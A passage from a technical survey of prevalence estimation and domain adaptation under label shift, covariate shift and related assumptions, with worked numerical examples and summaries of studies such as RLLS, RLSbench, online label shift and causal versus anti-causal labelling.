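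RLLS comes from Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. Instead of estimating the weights directly, it estimates their distance from no shift, θ = w − 1, and shrinks it in two steps. First, it looks for a θ that explains the change in the frequencies of the predicted labels, with a penalty on large values. It then uses only a fraction λ of the result:

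ŵ = 1 + λ · θ̂

Setting λ = 1 applies the estimate in full, and setting λ = 0 gives every example a weight of 1. In the running example, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.2 and 1.8 to 0.6 and 1.4, which would be correct if the prevalence were 30%.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the retrained classifier's loss exceeds the best achievable loss in its model class by at most

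training term + (1 − λ) · ‖θ‖ + λ · (error bound for θ̂)

The training term depends on the flexibility of the model, the size of the shift and the number of source examples. The second term is the cost of ignoring part of a real shift, and the third is the cost of trusting a noisy estimate. Since the bound is linear in λ, it is lowest at 0 or 1. The resulting rule is to use the full weights if the number of target items is at least

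1 / [θ_max² · (σ − 1/√n)²]

and no weights otherwise. Here θ_max is the largest shift the user expects, n is the number of source items, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The rule leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it gives only an order of magnitude. For a shift from 50% to 10% and 1,000 source items, it requires about 6 target items with the running example's classifier and about 2,300 with the weak one. Lipton and colleagues had already included a simpler safeguard, which sets all weights to 1 if the confusion matrix fails a check.

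Values of λ between 0 and 1 can be better than either extreme. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, with five of the ten classes rare, and tested on equal class proportions. No weighting worked best with very few target images, partial weighting with 10 to 500, and full weighting with more than 1,000. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10,000 images each in source and target, RLLS beat BBSE by the widest margins when the shift was large. But in some of their other experiments, unweighted training beat both methods.

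### Does weighting last in neural networks?

Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weighting largely disappears if training continues long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in either direction. The share of test images that a network labelled "dog" followed the weights early in training, but not after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values.

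The usual loss function, cross-entropy, explains this. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the loss of an example is approximately e^(−m), where m, the margin, measures how far the example is on the correct side of the boundary. Giving an example a weight of 9 has the same effect as subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from its margin. Training can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, and as they grow, the fixed difference of 2.2 matters less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that, for linear models that can separate the classes, the boundary converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, whatever the weights.

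Few photographs of cats and dogs are ambiguous, so weights arguably should not matter for classifying them. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so that the best decisions could depend on the weights. The weights still had little effect, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

Stopping training early preserves the effect of weighting, which may be why retraining worked for Lipton and colleagues, who trained for only 10 passes on CIFAR-10. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, also restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Relying on L2 regularisation is awkward because the effective weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, so discarding data may work where weighting fails.

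Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blamed the loss function rather than the size of the networks. They replaced its exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. A weight then changes the relative size of the margins, and the difference persists as training continues. They proved that in a simplified label shift problem, a linear classifier trained this way can reach an error close to zero, while the usual loss leaves an error of at least 1/8.

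The proof uses the cube of the usual weights, so a class that is ten times too rare gets a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In experiments with image classifiers trained to fit every example, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy, and larger weights again helped. But finding the best power requires testing, so this approach is less simple than setting each weight to q̂(y) / p(y). On cats and dogs, a competing loss was still 2% more accurate after extensive tuning.

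Vo's (2025) replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, supports the original finding. The weights no longer affected cat and dog predictions after about 230 passes through the training data. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect when the training classes were balanced, but not when one class was up to 16 times as common as the other, which is when a correction is most useful. On simple data with two curved classes, the weights permanently affected logistic regression, which could not separate the classes, but had no lasting effect on a small network that could. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the same behaviour in a simplified model of network training.

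These results favour correcting the outputs, provided that they are calibrated first.

### Adapting to new features and new proportions

Domain adaptation methods use unlabelled target data to adjust a model to features that look different from those in training. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 such methods in *RLSbench*, using data in which prevalence also changed. They used 14 datasets of images, text and tables with natural differences between source and target, such as tumour images from different hospitals. They resampled the target classes to create prevalence shifts of different sizes, which gave them 560 pairs of source and target data, and trained more than 30,000 models.

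Many of the methods improved on a model trained only on source data when prevalence changed little. Under the most severe changes in prevalence, all the popular methods except one, Noisy Student, did worse than that model. Garg, Erickson and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. During training, balance the source classes using their labels and the target classes using the model's own predictions.
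2. After training, estimate the target prevalence and correct the outputs.

Together, these steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when prevalence had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when prevalence had not changed. The second step slightly hurt three methods when prevalence had changed little. The corrected methods also beat several methods designed for combined shifts. On text, however, no adaptation method did better overall than the source-only model with corrected outputs.

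The estimators' guarantees do not apply here, because the features within each class changed. The estimators were still useful, probably because many of these changes were moderate, but correcting with the true prevalence worked better, which shows that better estimates would help.

### When prevalence keeps drifting

So far the target has been a single batch. In online label shift, items arrive over time, the class prevalence keeps changing, and in the hardest version the true labels never become available.

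Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, propose an algorithm that keeps the original classifier and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the current prevalence from earlier items.
2. Correct the classifier's output for the new item and predict its label.
3. Apply the inverse confusion matrix to the uncorrected output, which gives a new, very noisy estimate of prevalence.
4. Add this estimate to the record and update the running average.

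In the running example, a single positive label gives an estimate of 112.5% and a negative label gives −12.5%. These estimates are right on average but useless individually. Suppose prevalence is about 10% and rises by one percentage point every 100 items. An average over the last 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging over 1,000 items reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, but the estimate then lags about 5 points behind. With 400 items, the standard error is 2.4 points and the lag is 2. The best window depends on how fast prevalence changes, which nobody knows in advance, so the algorithm combines averages over many windows.

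Its guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with using the true prevalence at every step. Over T steps with K classes, the expected regret is at most of the order of

K^(1/6) · T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + √(K · T) / σ

apart from logarithmic factors. V is the sum of all changes in the class shares, so a rise from 10% to 30% with two classes adds 0.4. Here σ is the smallest singular value of a matrix containing the average outputs for each true class. If V stays bounded, the average regret per step falls by a factor of about 10 when T grows by a factor of 1,000. If prevalence keeps moving at the same rate, V grows with T and the average regret need not shrink. Baby and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

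The guarantee assumes label shift and a known confusion matrix. Errors in an estimated matrix would add up over time, so the number of steps should be at most on the order of the square root of the number of training items.

An earlier algorithm, ATLAS, from *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), has a guarantee of the same order in T and V but updates the model itself. Its theory requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. In Baby and colleagues' experiments, updating the model needed more data than correcting its outputs. Their own algorithms often improved accuracy by 1% to 3% over the alternatives.

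### When prevalence changes differently between groups

A disease may become more common in one group but not in another. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) examines how this affects a classifier that was fair when its developers tested it. The paper assumes label shift within each group, so each group's true and false positive rates stay the same.

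Suppose the running example's classifier has the same error rates in groups A and B, and both begin with a prevalence of 30%. Prevalence then rises to 50% in group A only:

| | Group A (50%) | Group B (30%) | Fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | Equalised odds |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | Equalised odds |
| Share labelled positive | 50% | 34% | Demographic parity |
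| Precision | 90% | 79% | Predictive parity |

Equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups, still holds. Demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive labels, and predictive parity, which requires equal precision, held before the change but now fail. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity before and after a change only if the changes in the two groups happen to balance.

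The TAP-GPPS method estimates prevalence separately in each group with EM or BBSE, corrects the probabilities, and chooses a cut-off for each group so that the groups receive equal shares of positive labels. On census data resampled to create the shift, with prevalences of 15% and 40% in the target, it reduced the gap in these shares from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

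Restoring demographic parity hardly requires a prevalence estimate, because the classifier's positive predictions in each group can be counted directly. On artificial data, adjusting the cut-offs without correcting the probabilities reduced the gap between groups from 10.6 to 2.3 points, and TAP-GPPS reduced it to 2.0. New prevalence estimates matter more for predictive parity, because precision depends on prevalence. They also make it possible to estimate accuracy without target labels.

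Restoring demographic parity also made the classifier less fair by another criterion, equalised odds. On the artificial data, the classifier had nearly satisfied equalised odds, but TAP-GPPS increased the gap in error rates between groups from about 3 to 15 points.

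## What happens when more than prevalence changes?

The adjusted count relies on error rates measured in the source. Suppose the false positive rate in the running example rises from 10% to 15% in the target. At a true prevalence of 10%, the classifier then labels 22.5% of all items positive, and the adjusted count is (0.225 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 15.6%. In general, if the rates change by Δtpr and Δfpr, the adjusted count is off by

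[q · Δtpr + (1 − q) · Δfpr] / (tpr − fpr)

where tpr and fpr are the old rates. A better classifier reduces this error. The same rise of 5 points in the false positive rate adds 5.6 points to the estimate in the running example and 22.5 points for the much worse classifier with a tpr of 0.6 and an fpr of 0.4. Classify and count would report 22.5% in the running example, so correcting with slightly wrong rates is still better here than not correcting.

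### Reviews of books and electronics

González and colleagues tested six methods under four kinds of shift, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Every method used logistic regression on word frequencies. In most of the experiments, reviews with four or five stars counted as positive and those with one or two as negative.

Under label shift, the methods ranked as expected. When prevalence differed by 0.5 between training and test, the probabilistic count had a mean error of 0.16, about as bad as classify and count (0.17), while EM's was only 0.02 to 0.03. The adjusted count had a mean error of nearly 0.09, mainly because it sometimes failed badly when one class made up only 2% of the training set. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the denominator of its formula was below 0.05.

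The team then changed the mix of products. The table shows mean errors in percentage points for a classifier trained without any reviews from the test category. The training prevalence was 50%.

| Training and test category | Test prevalence | Classify and count | Probabilistic count | Adjusted count | Probabilistic adjusted count | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, then books | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
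| Books, then electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Electronics, then books | 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Electronics, then books | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| Books, then electronics | 25% | 19.4 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Books, then electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

With prevalence fixed at 50%, the ranking from the label shift experiment reversed. The probabilistic count was the most accurate method, and EM was among the worst. (Repeating the training prevalence would have been exactly right.)

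The errors of classify and count suggest why correction made the estimates worse. They are consistent with a classifier that finds about 86% of positive reviews in the category it was trained on, but only about 65% of positive book reviews after training on electronics. At a prevalence of 50%, its count is therefore about 11 points too low. The adjusted count divides this error by the old difference between tpr and fpr, about 0.7, raising it to about 15 points. At a prevalence of 25%, classify and count would normally overestimate, but by luck the missed book reviews cancel most of the excess, leaving an error of 2.9 points.

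When prevalence changed as well, correction usually helped again, although no method was consistently best after a complete change of products. EM had the largest error in two of the table's four cases and the smallest in one. When prevalence changed by 50 points instead of 25, EM was the most accurate in three of four cases, but its errors still ranged from 8 to 21 points.

Less drastic changes in the product mix gave a clearer result. When the share of book reviews differed by 50 percentage points between training and test but prevalence stayed at 50%, EM's error was 2 to 3 points and the probabilistic count's was a little over 1. When prevalence also moved by 25 points, EM's error was still 2 to 3 points, while the probabilistic count's was 10 to 12. Correcting unnecessarily therefore added much less error than failing to correct. EM also performed well in LeQua's mixed-shift task.

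### Hidden subclasses

A class often contains several unlabelled subclasses. For example, ecologists group plankton species into broader classes, and a class may grow because only one of its species has multiplied. The distribution of features within the class then changes along with its prevalence, even if every species looks the same as before.

Suppose there are two strains of flu, each affecting 25% of the source population. A test detects all cases of strain A and 80% of cases of strain B, so its overall tpr is 0.9. It also gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. Strain A then disappears, leaving a population in which one third have strain B and the rest are healthy. The test is positive for 0.8 · 1/3 + 0.1 · 2/3 = 33.3% of people, which equals the true prevalence. The adjusted count lowers this to 29.2%, because it assumes that the test still detects 90% of cases.

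González and colleagues found a similar effect. In their training data, two thirds of the positive reviews were about books and two thirds of the negative ones were about electronics. They changed the prevalence in the test samples only by adding or removing positive book reviews. All the corrected methods did worse than under label shift of the same size, but classify-and-count and the probabilistic count did better.

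The uncorrected methods improved because two errors partly cancelled. Removing positive book reviews lowers the prevalence, which normally causes these methods to overestimate it. But most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, and the classifier missed more of these because the training data contained fewer of them.

Labelling the subclasses would turn this back into ordinary label shift, but estimating their shares requires a classifier that can tell them apart.

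### A change in what the class means

To simulate concept shift, González and colleagues changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive. All five ratings were equally common in training and testing. If reviews with two or more stars count as positive in training, the training prevalence is 80%. If only five-star reviews count in testing, the true prevalence falls to 20%, but the mix of reviews is the same, so a method that uses only their text can be expected to still estimate about 80%.

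Every method's error grew with the difference between the two definitions. Estimates were too high when the test definition was stricter and too low when it was looser. Only new information, such as labels that follow the new definition, can solve this problem.

A change of definition can also make a poor method look good. In one experiment, prevalence rose from 50% to 75% and the probabilistic count was about 15 points too low. When the test data also used a stricter definition of positive, some reviews that the classifier labeled positive counted as negative. This raised the estimate relative to the true prevalence and reduced the error.

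None of the six methods was robust to all the shifts. The corrected methods were much better when prevalence changed and usually tolerated a moderate change in the product mix, but none of them could handle a new definition.

### Averaging the old probabilities

Under covariate shift, the source posteriors stay correct, so their average over the target items (the probabilistic count) gives the right prevalence even if prevalence changes. In the earlier smoking example, it gave the correct 6.5%.

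González and colleagues recommend the probabilistic count only when prevalence is unlikely to change much. This advice is stricter than the theory requires and reflects how they varied prevalence. They resampled positive and negative reviews within each product category, which changes P(Y ∣ X) as label shift does. Their combined shift was therefore no longer covariate shift in the strict sense.

The method also requires every kind of item in the target to occur in the source. If 20% of the target population uses e-cigarettes and nobody in the source did, the source data contain no information about e-cigarette users' risk. A classifier will still give these users a probability, but only by extrapolating. A classifier trained on books and applied to electronics has much the same problem, which may explain why even the probabilistic count was off by about 6 points.

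*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives a second estimator that can serve as a cross-check. The estimator weights each source item by how common its features are in the target relative to the source, then calculates the weighted share of positives. In the smoking example, smokers fall from 40% to 10% of the population and get a weight of 0.25, while non-smokers get a weight of 1.5. Ill smokers make up 8% of the source and ill non-smokers 3%, so the estimate is 0.25 · 8% + 1.5 · 3% = 6.5%.

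### Why calibrated scores may not be enough

Label shift survives any simplification of the features, which is why the adjusted count needs only a classifier's labels. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, warns that covariate shift is more fragile. Consider three groups of people whose risks of a disease stay the same:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
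| Share who are ill | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of source population | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of target population | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A classifier gives high-risk people a score of 0.8 and low-risk and medium-risk people a score of 0.2. Both scores are perfectly calibrated in the source, where 20% of the low-risk and medium-risk people combined are ill. In the target, the true prevalence has risen from 35% to 42.5% because many people have moved from the low-risk to the medium-risk group. The probabilistic count does not change from 35%, because those two groups get the same score and a quarter of people still score 0.8.

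Tasche proved that simplified features preserve covariate shift for every target that the source covers if and only if they predict the class as well as the full features do. A score meets this condition if the true source posterior can be calculated from it. A yes-or-no label almost never meets it, and leaving out a relevant risk factor can also break the covariate shift assumption. Calibration in the source is therefore not enough for the probabilistic count under covariate shift, although it is enough for EM under label shift if the scores also distinguish the classes.

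When estimating the posterior directly is too difficult, he suggests probing, which trains many classifiers that each weight false positives against false negatives differently. An ideal classifier with cut-off t labels an item positive if its posterior is above t. An item with a posterior of 0.7 is therefore labelled positive at 70% of evenly spaced cut-offs, and the share of items labelled positive, averaged over all the classifiers, approximates the average posterior. As of 2022, nobody had thoroughly tested probing for quantification.

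Moreo later tested the probabilistic count with modern text classifiers. He trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on one of three collections of film or business reviews and gradually replaced the test reviews with ones from another collection. The probabilistic count was more accurate than EM, KDEy and probabilistic adjusted count, and even classify and count tended to beat these three. Recalibrating the scores with a method designed for covariate shift and then averaging them was among the best approaches overall. But all three collections were half positive and half negative, so prevalence changed only by chance, and the test did not measure how well the probabilistic count handles covariate shift that changes prevalence.

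### Reweighting the labelled data

The weights from Tasche's second estimator can also fix methods designed for label shift, because they show how the features within each class have changed. In the smoking example, the source has 8 ill smokers for every 3 ill non-smokers. After weighting, the ratio is 2 to 4.5, so smokers make up 31% of the ill, as they do in the target.

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* applies this idea to KDEy when the items form a network. Labelled items get more weight if they are close to the target items, for example if a random walk along the links often leads from one to the other. The experiments used five networks of documents or products, with target samples drawn from small neighbourhoods.

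Weighting improved KDEy's average rank, but the gains were often small. With the best classifier and samples drawn by random walks, the error per class fell from 4.7 to 4.2 percentage points on the CiteSeer citation network and from 9.4 to 9.0 on the PubMed citation network. On PubMed, the plain probabilistic count did better than both weighted and unweighted KDEy, with an error of 5.5 points. Giving unconnected items no weight usually made the estimates worse, because too few labelled items remained.

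### Weaker assumptions

Several assumptions allow more to change than label shift does:

| Assumption | What stays the same | What may change besides prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant density ratio | How many times more common each feature value is in one class than in the other | How common each feature value is, by the same factor in both classes |
| Sparse joint shift | Features within each class, among items that share the same values of a few chosen features | The chosen features and their relation to the class |
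| Generalised label shift | Some summary of the features within each class | Everything the summary leaves out |
| Factorizable joint shift | The density ratio, up to a constant factor | The constant factor, and how common each feature value is |

An invariant density ratio is enough for EM but not for the adjusted count, as the earlier example with mild symptoms showed.

Chen and colleagues introduced sparse joint shift in 2022. It suits cases in which a risk factor such as smoking affects both the disease and its symptoms. In the earlier example, 40% of healthy smokers and 10% of healthy non-smokers cough. Suppose that 80% of ill people do, whether or not they smoke. In the target, 52% of smokers and 24% of non-smokers cough. A separate adjusted count for each group gives

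- smokers: (0.52 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 30% ill
- non-smokers: (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 20% ill

If 10% of the target population smokes, the overall prevalence is 21%. A single adjusted count using the source population's overall rates would give only about 10%, because that population had more smokers and therefore more of its healthy people had a cough.

The separate counts remain correct even if the number of smokers and the risk within each group both change. Label shift is the special case with no chosen features. Each additional chosen feature allows more kinds of change but leaves fewer features for estimating prevalence, and choosing every feature leaves none.

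Covariate shift is generally not a special case of sparse joint shift, but both can occur together. This happens, for example, if the share of smokers changes but the distribution of everything else stays the same among smokers and among non-smokers. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) calls this sparse covariate shift.

Generalised label shift suits changes that are irrelevant to the class, such as the beach behind the cow in the earlier example. If a classifier uses only the animal's shape, and the distribution of shapes within each class stays the same, its error rates carry over and the adjusted count works. A suitable summary of the features is hard to find without target labels. It is wrong to make the summary's overall distribution the same in source and target, because that distribution should change when prevalence does.

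Factorizable joint shift includes both label shift and covariate shift, but Tasche found it too weak to determine prevalence without further constraints. In the earlier flu example, prevalence would be 50% under label shift and 17% under covariate shift, while under factorizable joint shift any prevalence strictly between 0% and 100% fits the same data. Setting the constant factor in the table to 1 gives an invariant density ratio, and prevalence can then be identified if the features distinguish the classes.

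### Classes that the source lacks

If a class disappears, label shift can still hold. González and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 9 and applied to binary numbers, where the prevalence of digits 2 to 9 is zero. If a new class appears, however, the source contains no examples of its features, and none of the assumptions in the table solves this problem.

With two known classes, suppose a share e of the target belongs to a new class, and the classifier labels a share r of these new items positive. The adjusted count then differs from the true share of positives by

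e · (r − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the running example, suppose the target is 10% positive, 80% negative and 10% new. If the classifier labels 10% of the new items positive, as it does with negatives, the estimated prevalence is still 10%. The estimate rises to 15% if the classifier labels half of the new items positive, and to 20% if it labels 90% of them positive. EM gives the same estimates when the classifier outputs only two scores.

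With more classes, the new items may distort some estimates and leave others unchanged. Suppose the earlier classifier for flu, colds and allergies labels patients with a new disease as flu 45% of the time, as a cold 45% and as an allergy 10%. The adjusted count treats 100 such patients as about 42 cases of flu and 58 colds. It adds no allergies because the classifier also labels 10% of flu cases and 10% of colds as allergies.

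Even soft matching, which can leave some items unassigned, fails if patients with the new disease have the same mix of symptoms as a group of flu and cold patients. The unlabelled data are then the same with or without the new disease, so someone would have to diagnose some of the patients to discover it.

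## How can one tell which kind of shift has occurred?

In the running example, half of the training items were positive and the classifier was right on 90% of each class. It now labels 18% of the target items positive. Under label shift, the adjusted count correctly gives a prevalence of 10%. Under covariate shift with stable posteriors, the share of true positives is still 90% among items labelled positive and 10% among items labelled negative, so the prevalence is 0.18 · 0.9 + 0.82 · 0.1 = 24.4%.

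Both readings fit the classifier's labels perfectly, and more unlabelled items would only give a more precise estimate of the share labelled positive, now 18%. That share has fallen by 32 percentage points. The adjusted count divides this change by 0.8, the difference between tpr and fpr, which gives a 40-point fall in prevalence. Averaging the old probabilities multiplies the change by 0.8, which gives a fall of 25.6 points.

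Checking a few labels can usually show which shift has occurred. If someone checks 20 of the items labelled positive, about 10 will be truly positive under label shift and about 18 under covariate shift. A rule that chooses covariate shift when at least 15 are truly positive, and label shift otherwise, would be wrong about 2% of the time under label shift and about 1% of the time under covariate shift. If only 4 were truly positive, neither explanation would be plausible. Checking 20 random target items would be much less informative, because they would contain about 2 positives in one case and 5 in the other.

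### What richer scores can reveal

A classifier that gives several scores allows a partial test without labels. Under label shift, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the source score distributions for positives and negatives. The last two columns show two possible targets for the earlier four-score classifier. In both, 18% of items score above 0.5.

| Score | Source positives | Source negatives | Target A | Target B |
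|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 70% | 2% | 8.8% | 3% |
| 0.71 | 20% | 8% | 9.2% | 15% |
| 0.29 | 8% | 20% | 18.8% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 70% | 63.2% | 42% |

Target A is exactly the mixture with 10% positives. Target B cannot be a mixture of the two classes, because 40% of its items score 0.29, compared with at most 20% in either class. With 1,000 items, that gap is too large to be chance, so label shift does not hold. The adjusted count uses only the 18%, so it would still return 10% for target B, with no indication that the assumption had failed.

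Ruling out label shift is not enough to determine the prevalence. If the posteriors are stable, the prevalence in target B is 26%. But a new camera that makes every image blurrier could also push scores towards the middle, and then the old posteriors would be wrong.

A good fit does not prove label shift either. Target A could also result from covariate shift, with a prevalence of 22%. Unlabelled data cannot rule out stable posteriors, because any mix of familiar items is compatible with them. But covariate shift would produce an exact mixture of the two classes only by coincidence. This coincidence becomes less likely as the number of distinct scores grows, so a close fit in a large sample is some evidence for label shift.

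### Do error rates stay fixed?

Unlabelled data alone can't settle the question, so researchers usually ask whether the class causes the features. A 2005 exchange about ROC curves set out both sides. A ROC curve stays the same when prevalence changes only if tpr and fpr stay the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that it is unreasonable to expect constant rates if some features cause the class, or if a class has subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

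Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, recount their example of a golfer who plays only on days with pleasant weather and no other commitments. Suppose that weather and commitments are independent, and that a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day:

| | Source | Better weather | Fewer commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
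| Pleasant days | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Free days | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Days with golf | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| Adjusted count | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| Probabilistic count | 25% | 40% | 25% |

Golf becomes equally common in the last two columns, but the false positive rate doubles in one and halves in the other. The new prevalence alone is therefore not enough to predict the error rates. The probabilistic count is right when the weather changes, but it does not account for a change in commitments, which are not among the classifier's inputs.

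Fawcett and Flach accepted this for tasks in which features cause the class, but replied that in many others the class causes the features. Their examples included epidemics and a factory that coats fluorescent tubes, where an underheated element leaves an uneven coating. As the elements age, more tubes are defective, but the defects look the same.

They also conceded the point about subclasses. In mobile phone fraud, for example, legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and these groups may grow at different rates.

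Neither side claimed that its kind of task was more common. Webb and Ting urged researchers to test the assumption. Fawcett and Flach agreed in principle but asked what researchers should do instead, since nobody abandons a method without a better alternative. Alternatives for estimating prevalence now include calibrated probabilities and labelled target samples.

### Labels that exist before a text and labels that readers assign

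*The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* (Card and Smith, 2018) argued that quantification research had assumed label shift in many cases where it was unlikely to hold. The paper distinguished intrinsic labels, which exist before a text and influence its wording, from extrinsic labels, which readers assign after reading it. For example, who wrote an anonymous essay is an intrinsic label, while whether a news article presents a policy mainly as an economic issue is an extrinsic one.

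Card and Smith's case is strongest for trained annotators who follow fixed instructions. Suppose articles on the economics of immigration discuss farm workers in one year and software engineers in the next. The words in the "economic" class change, so P(X ∣ Y) changes, but annotators would give any one article the same label in either year. It is then more reasonable to assume that P(Y ∣ X) stays the same. Card and Smith also treat disagreements between annotators as part of P(Y ∣ X) rather than as mistakes about a true label.

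They tested the idea by training on documents from one period and estimating proportions in a later one. Two datasets had extrinsic labels: how news articles framed an issue, and whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful. A probabilistic count tuned for calibration had the lowest average error on these datasets, and the adjusted count did worse than classify and count. The other two datasets had intrinsic labels: the city of a Yelp review, and the sentiment of tweets, judged by emoticons that the researchers then removed. No method was significantly better than all the others on these two.

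The experiment supports the distinction only weakly. Prevalence changed little over time, which favours methods that stay close to the training prevalence. Card and Smith suggest this as a reason why the calibrated probabilistic count also did well with intrinsic labels, but it could equally explain why it did well with extrinsic ones. When they removed tweets to create a large change in prevalence, the adjusted count did far better than a probabilistic count, as expected, because removing the tweets created label shift.

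The best argument for label shift in text is that many writers form their opinion before they start writing. Card and Smith cite Hopkins and King, who argued in 2010 that bloggers first decide what sentiment to convey and then write the post.

Within the same task, labels can cause features or features can cause labels, depending on who supplied the labels and when. Jin and colleagues give the example of intent classification, where the intent causes the text if writers state it before they write, but the text causes the label if other people infer the intent afterwards. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators chose a passage and then wrote a question about it, so the answer came first, whereas in Natural Questions the questions were search queries and the answers came later. Researchers often merge such datasets, so Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction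 when collecting data.

They also suggest inferring the direction from the data when it is unknown, for instance by checking which order allows a shorter description. This check failed on one of their six translation datasets.

### An editing test for images

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a test. If editing the image beforehand could have changed the label, the image causes the label. A biopsy result would be the same however someone altered the photograph of a skin lesion, so predicting the result from the photograph is anti-causal. But if a dermatologist labels the lesion "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, editing the photograph could change the label. The same photographs can therefore belong to a causal or an anti-causal task, depending on how they were labelled.

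Some cases remain unclear. A radiologist's report seems to be an effect of the scan, but it may also draw on blood tests. An experienced doctor's visual diagnoses may match biopsy results closely enough to stand in for the disease itself. Castro and colleagues say there may be no single correct answer, and ask researchers to state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

Knowing whether a task is causal or anti-causal does not establish which kind of shift has occurred. In anti-causal tasks, Castro and colleagues distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in how the disease appears in the body, which they call manifestation shift. In causal tasks, either the population or the annotators' standards may change. A new scanner can alter the images in both kinds of task.

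### How the items were selected

How researchers collect data can matter more than the causal direction. Doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious. Suppose researchers train a classifier on biopsied lesions and then apply it to all lesions. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, but appearance determined which lesions entered the training data. As Castro and colleagues explain, selection based only on the image leaves P(Y ∣ X) unchanged, so this is covariate shift even though the task is anti-causal.

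Label shift can also occur when features cause labels, as when readers rate reviews as helpful or unhelpful. If researchers collect equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews, choosing at random within each class, P(X ∣ Y) stays the same and the result is label shift. Fawcett and Flach made the same point about ROC curves, which remain useful under this kind of sampling in either causal direction.

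Researchers still disagree about how to name such cases. Moreo discusses a calibration method for classifiers trained on roughly balanced classes and used where a few classes dominate. Its designers called this covariate shift because the overall distribution of features, P(X), changes. Moreo considers it label shift because, in his view, only the class proportions have changed. P(X) can change under both kinds of shift, so Moreo is right if the distribution of features within each class stays the same.

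### When the conclusion depends on the assumption

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) develops Card and Smith's distinction for researchers who use a ready-made classifier. For example, a customer decides whether to recommend a product before writing a review, while other customers decide whether the review is helpful after reading it. Wu and Resnick add that the relation between scores and labels is not guaranteed to be stable even when the label is decided after reading the text, because, as Tasche explained, items with the same score can have different features and different probabilities of a positive label.

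The mixture estimate assumes label shift, and the probabilistic count assumes that a given calibrated score corresponds to the same class probability after the shift. Both assumptions were simulated with a strong and a weak classifier.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture estimate | Probabilistic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
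| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning of each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both classifiers gave good estimates under the right assumption, but only the strong classifier came close under the wrong one. If the classifier in the running example had a tpr of 0.99 and an fpr of 0.01, the two assumptions would give estimates of 10% and 11.6% instead of 10% and 24.4%. Improving the classifier can therefore be an alternative to determining which kind of shift has occurred.

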